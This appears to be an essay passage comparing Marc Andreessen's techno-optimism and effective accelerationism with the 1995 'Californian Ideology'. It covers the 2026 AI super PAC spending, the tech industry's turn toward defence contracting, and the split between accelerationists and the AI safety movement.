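Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser, founded the browser company Netscape, and now runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He called the Californian Ideology "real and correct" in January 2025, in *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. The fullest statement of his views is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which Fortune (2023) described as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. It ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", including Kelly, Brand, Rossetto and Gilder. Andreessen openly claims their inheritance, so the manifesto is a good text to compare with the six claims in the 1995 essay.

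Andreessen states the belief in liberation outright when he writes that technology is "liberatory" of human potential and of the human soul. He expects cheap energy and AI to make physical goods cost as little as pencils, and he wants 50 billion people or more to enjoy those goods.

His determinism is less consistent. He writes that a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation spirals upward forever, and he quotes Kurzweil's law that each technological advance speeds up the next. But he then calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology to ensure that the law is fulfilled, though a law of nature would hold without it. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and people are responsible for it, which a determinist could not accept. Gingrich's circle was inconsistent in the same way in 1994.

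He follows Friedrich Hayek in believing that no central planner can know enough to run an economy. His list of enemies includes statism, central planning, monopolies and cartels. But he thinks profits are compatible with a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, because they pay for it, and he wants America to be militarily strong. Like the technology founders surveyed in 2017, he is less hostile to public spending than a strict libertarian. He does reject a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which he says would turn people into zoo animals.

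Andreessen's idea of rebellion differs from the hippies'. He begins with "We are being lied to" and later praises "rebelling against the status quo", but he says the lies have lasted six decades, which dates their beginning to about 1963. Barbrook and Cameron's Californians saw the 1960s as the start of their liberation, while Andreessen thinks that is roughly when things went wrong. He takes his model of a rebel from an earlier period, paraphrasing a line about violence and beauty from "a manifesto of a different time and place", the Futurist Manifesto of 1909. Its Italian author, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, later helped write the founding programme of the Fascist movement and is another of Andreessen's patron saints. This doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, but it is a strange choice for an heir of the *Whole Earth Catalog*.

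The charge of forgetting public money fits Andreessen's manifesto better than it fits Andreessen himself. In the manifesto, he writes that "we invented the Internet" to solve a problem of isolation and doesn't mention who paid. In the Times interview, though, he calls himself a product of the state universities and describes an "incredible influx" of federal money for supercomputers and what became the internet. He also defends Al Gore, who championed that spending in the Senate. Andreessen worked on Mosaic at the University of Illinois, in one of the supercomputing centres that NSF had built its network to connect. *Marc Andreessen Is a Traitor* (Gurri, 2025) accuses technology's oligarchs of turning against the system that made them. If Andreessen did this, he still clearly remembered what the system had done for him.

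The last claim is that the ideology serves skilled workers and the companies that employ them. Andreessen, however, describes conflict between these workers and companies. He complained to Douthat that young employees had become radicals, and that "the kids turned on capitalism in a very fundamental way". Schneider notes his dismay that staff at companies he had invested in were questioning the effects of their products and even the for-profit corporation. In 1995 Barbrook and Cameron thought the ideology bound programmers to their employers. When Andreessen later praised it, he was allied with employers and wanted programmers to believe in it again.

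### "Existential risk" on the list of enemies

Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the "Precautionary Principle". He also says it is a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was delayed.

Andreessen's list puts researchers who fear extinction together with researchers who study algorithmic discrimination, although many in the second group think the first are a dangerous distraction. He has in effect made his own version of TESCREAL, grouping people who oppose each other but look alike to him.

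He had argued against the fear of AI more carefully that June, in an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that a machine is not alive and so has no more reason to kill us than a toaster does. This misses Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, which doesn't require the machine to be alive or to have wishes. He also compared the campaign for AI regulation with Prohibition, which sincere Baptists demanded and bootleggers profited from. The Baptists are people who really fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want rules that keep out competitors. This is ideology critique, close to what critics on the left say about Anthropic. Andreessen did not apply it to himself, though as an investor in AI companies he had an obvious interest in light regulation.

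*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* roughly measures how far Andreessen is from other executives. Héctor Pérez-Urbina of Cambridge coded sentences in two texts by each of seven technology leaders. He counted those that treated technology as the superior answer to social problems, subtracted those that resisted this view, gave extra weight to the strongest statements and adjusted for length. Both of Andreessen's texts were extreme and almost entirely one-sided. A 2023 text by Dario Amodei on Anthropic's safety policy was the clearest outlier in the other direction, while his more hopeful 2024 essay scored as tempered optimism. The exact scores don't mean much, because the sample is small and one researcher chose the weights, but the gap between Andreessen and Amodei is large enough that some error wouldn't eliminate it.

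### Effective accelerationism

The first two names on Andreessen's list of saints are pseudonyms, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. They helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on social media in 2022. The movement's name is a joke about effective altruism. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and founded a company, Extropic, to make AI chips. Its name comes from extropy, the idea that also gave the Extropians their name.

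The movement's founders started from thermodynamics. Some physicists think that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture energy and disperse it, and that life is one result. The founders extended this idea to civilisation, arguing that markets and machines are better and better ways of using energy, so the universe favours bigger and more intelligent civilisations. They felt no particular loyalty to biological life, and they told readers that nobody could stop the acceleration, so everyone might as well embrace it.

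Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A forest fire also disperses energy efficiently, but that is no reason to help it spread. The argument from inevitability is no better, but it has persuaded people outside the movement. Torres told Sirius about becoming a transhumanist years ago for much the same reason. The technologies seemed certain to come, so opposing them was pointless and one might as well help them turn out well.

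Effective accelerationism comes closer than anything in the safety movement to what Barbrook and Cameron described. It combines faith in markets with the belief that politics cannot change the future. But its ideas are only partly Californian in origin. The term "techno-capital" comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s and later wrote "The Dark Enlightenment", an attack on democracy. Land expected capitalism to produce machine intelligence and leave humanity behind. Andreessen borrowed the term but insisted that the techno-capital machine "works for us".

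### Spending on the 2026 elections

In August 2025, investors and OpenAI's president launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network began with around $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. The network wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws such as New York's RAISE Act. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them.

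Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act. It spent more than $8.1 million against him when he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. A rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million in his favour. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First's donors included Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit connected with the network, on condition that the money did not go to elections. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

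The industry mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On election night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

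AI groups on both sides spent $79 million over the cycle. Some accounts combine this with the larger sum spent by the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million on the losing side of the first twelve competitive races to be called and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that was crypto money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that crypto groups also back safe candidates to improve their record, which makes it hard to trust claims of political power based on such spending.

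The campaign fits the Californian Ideology's hostility to regulation. But Andreessen praises local knowledge and distrusts central authority, while his network asks the federal government to overrule the states. A libertarian could defend this because one federal law that prevents fifty state laws may leave companies with fewer rules, although preventing those laws requires a strong central government.

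Andreessen and Horowitz may also have had plainer motives. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), they called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Masnick (2026), writing in Techdirt, finds this hard to believe from Andreessen, a long-serving board member of Meta. He thinks the two men backed Donald Trump for access and power, and points to how offended they were that President Biden would not meet them. Compact's *The Nerd Reich* sorts explanations of Silicon Valley's move to the right into those based on material interest and those based on belief. Barbrook would not see these as competing, since he thinks interests produce beliefs. We can't separate the two explanations in Andreessen's case, because his beliefs align with his financial interests.

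### Whether the ideology has changed

Schneider argued in 2025 that the ideology was still thriving, with Andreessen as his main example. He thinks it survives because people forget how their society used to do something once a new technology undermines it. He calls this "innovation amnesia". For instance, people admire ride-hailing apps and stop asking for decent buses. He also acknowledges that the ideology seemed to be weakening during Trump's first term, when technology workers staged walkouts, formed unions and forced their employers to drop military and immigration contracts.

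That retreat is hard to explain by class. The workers had much the same jobs and stock options in 2018 as in 2014, yet many of them stopped holding the beliefs that a class explanation would predict. Schneider suggests that AI has since weakened them by threatening their jobs. If so, the ideology may have returned more because employees kept quiet than because they changed their minds.

American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (2025), written by someone who identifies with the industry, argues the opposite, that the technology industry no longer has a single culture. It says the industry has split into movements that include effective altruism, a "progress" movement concerned with scientific and economic growth, the New Right, and people who want to found new states online, and that most of these movements want to improve government or use it. The article calls the new outlook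 more Hamiltonian than Jeffersonian, after Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, who wanted a strong national government that supported industry. The article dates Barbrook and Cameron's essay to 1992 in the text, but its footnote gives the correct year, 1995.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is good evidence for this view because it has worked with NSF on better ways to fund research, which someone who scorned the state would not bother to do. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which the article also cites, is much weaker evidence, because Musk joined the government to shrink it, and a person can do that out of contempt. The article also cites a finding that supports Barbrook and Cameron. In the 2017 survey, founders were nearly twice as likely as the public to believe "all change is good in the long run".

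Schneider and the American Affairs article describe partly different groups. Schneider writes about investors and chief executives who want fewer rules, while the article mostly covers writers and think tanks that want the government to build things. Both describe an industry that has moved much closer to Washington, but they differ on whether it did so to help the state or to use it.

### Missiles and the defence budget

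The alliance is closest in defence. *Silicon Valley Goes To War* (Fang, 2026) begins with Y Combinator, the investment programme that helped launch Airbnb and Reddit. In August 2024, Y Combinator backed its first weapons company, a start-up that planned to build cheap anti-ship missiles. Investment in American defence start-ups grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to around $3 billion a year. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in early 2024 and won a $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025, the same month Anthropic announced a version of its model for defence and intelligence agencies.

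This would have been hard to imagine in 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees protested against a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon and the company let the contract lapse. The historian Susannah Glickman says on a Lawfare podcast that defence start-ups grew close to the Republicans about halfway through Biden's term, partly because of how they felt officials had treated their work on the war in Ukraine. Andreessen also told the Hoover Institution that the military needed better technology.

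Fang calls this a return, since federal money helped build Silicon Valley. Stanford's federal grants and contracts grew from less than $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960. Before the personal computer, Lockheed's missile and space division was the largest employer in Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley. Barbrook and Cameron made the same point about California in 1995.

Military contracts therefore continue the dependence on government that the essay described. But Barbrook and Cameron also thought the Californians were hiding from the fact that the government had paid for their success, which isn't true of executives who boast of serving the Pentagon. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, would have agreed with them about the history of Silicon Valley, though they would have hated the lesson he draws from it. He complains that engineers came to see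 the government as an obstacle and wasted their talents on delivery apps.

Faith in competition has survived. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, jokes that everyone has given up on communism except Cuba and the Department of Defense, and he wants start-ups to compete with the five big defense contractors. He wants the state to spend heavily, but to buy like a customer in a market. The original circle around Wired wanted government to stop regulating and planning. Sankar also wants it to stop planning, but he wants it to keep buying, which is closer to how the industry had always made its money.

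The 100 leading venture-backed defence companies still receive less than 1% of the Pentagon's budget, according to Fang. They have attracted more than $70 billion of private capital, compared with $29 billion in federal awards. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also describes such firms' share of the nearly $1 trillion budget as relatively small but growing fast. These companies do not yet depend on public money as Lockheed did, but their investors are evidently betting that they will.

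### One ideology or two

The best argument that accelerationists and the safety movement share an ideology is how much they agree on. Andreessen, Altman and Amodei all say that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI. Fang objects that there is no firm evidence that superintelligence is among Beijing's top priorities, and that talk of a race suits companies that want chips, contracts and data centres. Both super PAC networks drew on fortunes made in AI, and neither proposed public ownership of AI. Verdon and Yudkowsky both took ideas from the Extropians, and both hope that minds greater than ours will one day spread among the stars. A voter who has just rejected a data centre might see the two sides as factions of one small group.

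This argument is strong when applied to companies but weaker when applied to campaigners, who mostly want the race to stop. Brennan's objection to grouping the two camps together still applies.

The best argument that accelerationists and the safety movement have different ideologies is that they mainly share an expectation of superhuman machines, but disagree about politics. That expectation was never distinctively Californian. Haldane and Bernal's successors brought it to California, and Kelly, Gilder and Sirius, who belonged to the culture around *Wired*, don't share it. Barbrook and Cameron's Californian Ideology was the political conclusion that people should leave the future to engineers and the market. Accelerationists accept this conclusion, at least when the government is regulating the industry rather than buying from it. The safety movement rejects it, as Joy did in 2000 without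 sharing Yudkowsky's hopes.

The second argument is better for deciding whether the 1995 diagnosis applies, because it compares the camps on the beliefs that the diagnosis was about. The first is better for a historian who wants to know where both camps got their picture of the future. Anthropic is a hard case for either argument because it builds AI as fast as its rivals do and sells it to the military, but also warns that the technology may be catastrophic and supports a group that wants stronger safeguards.
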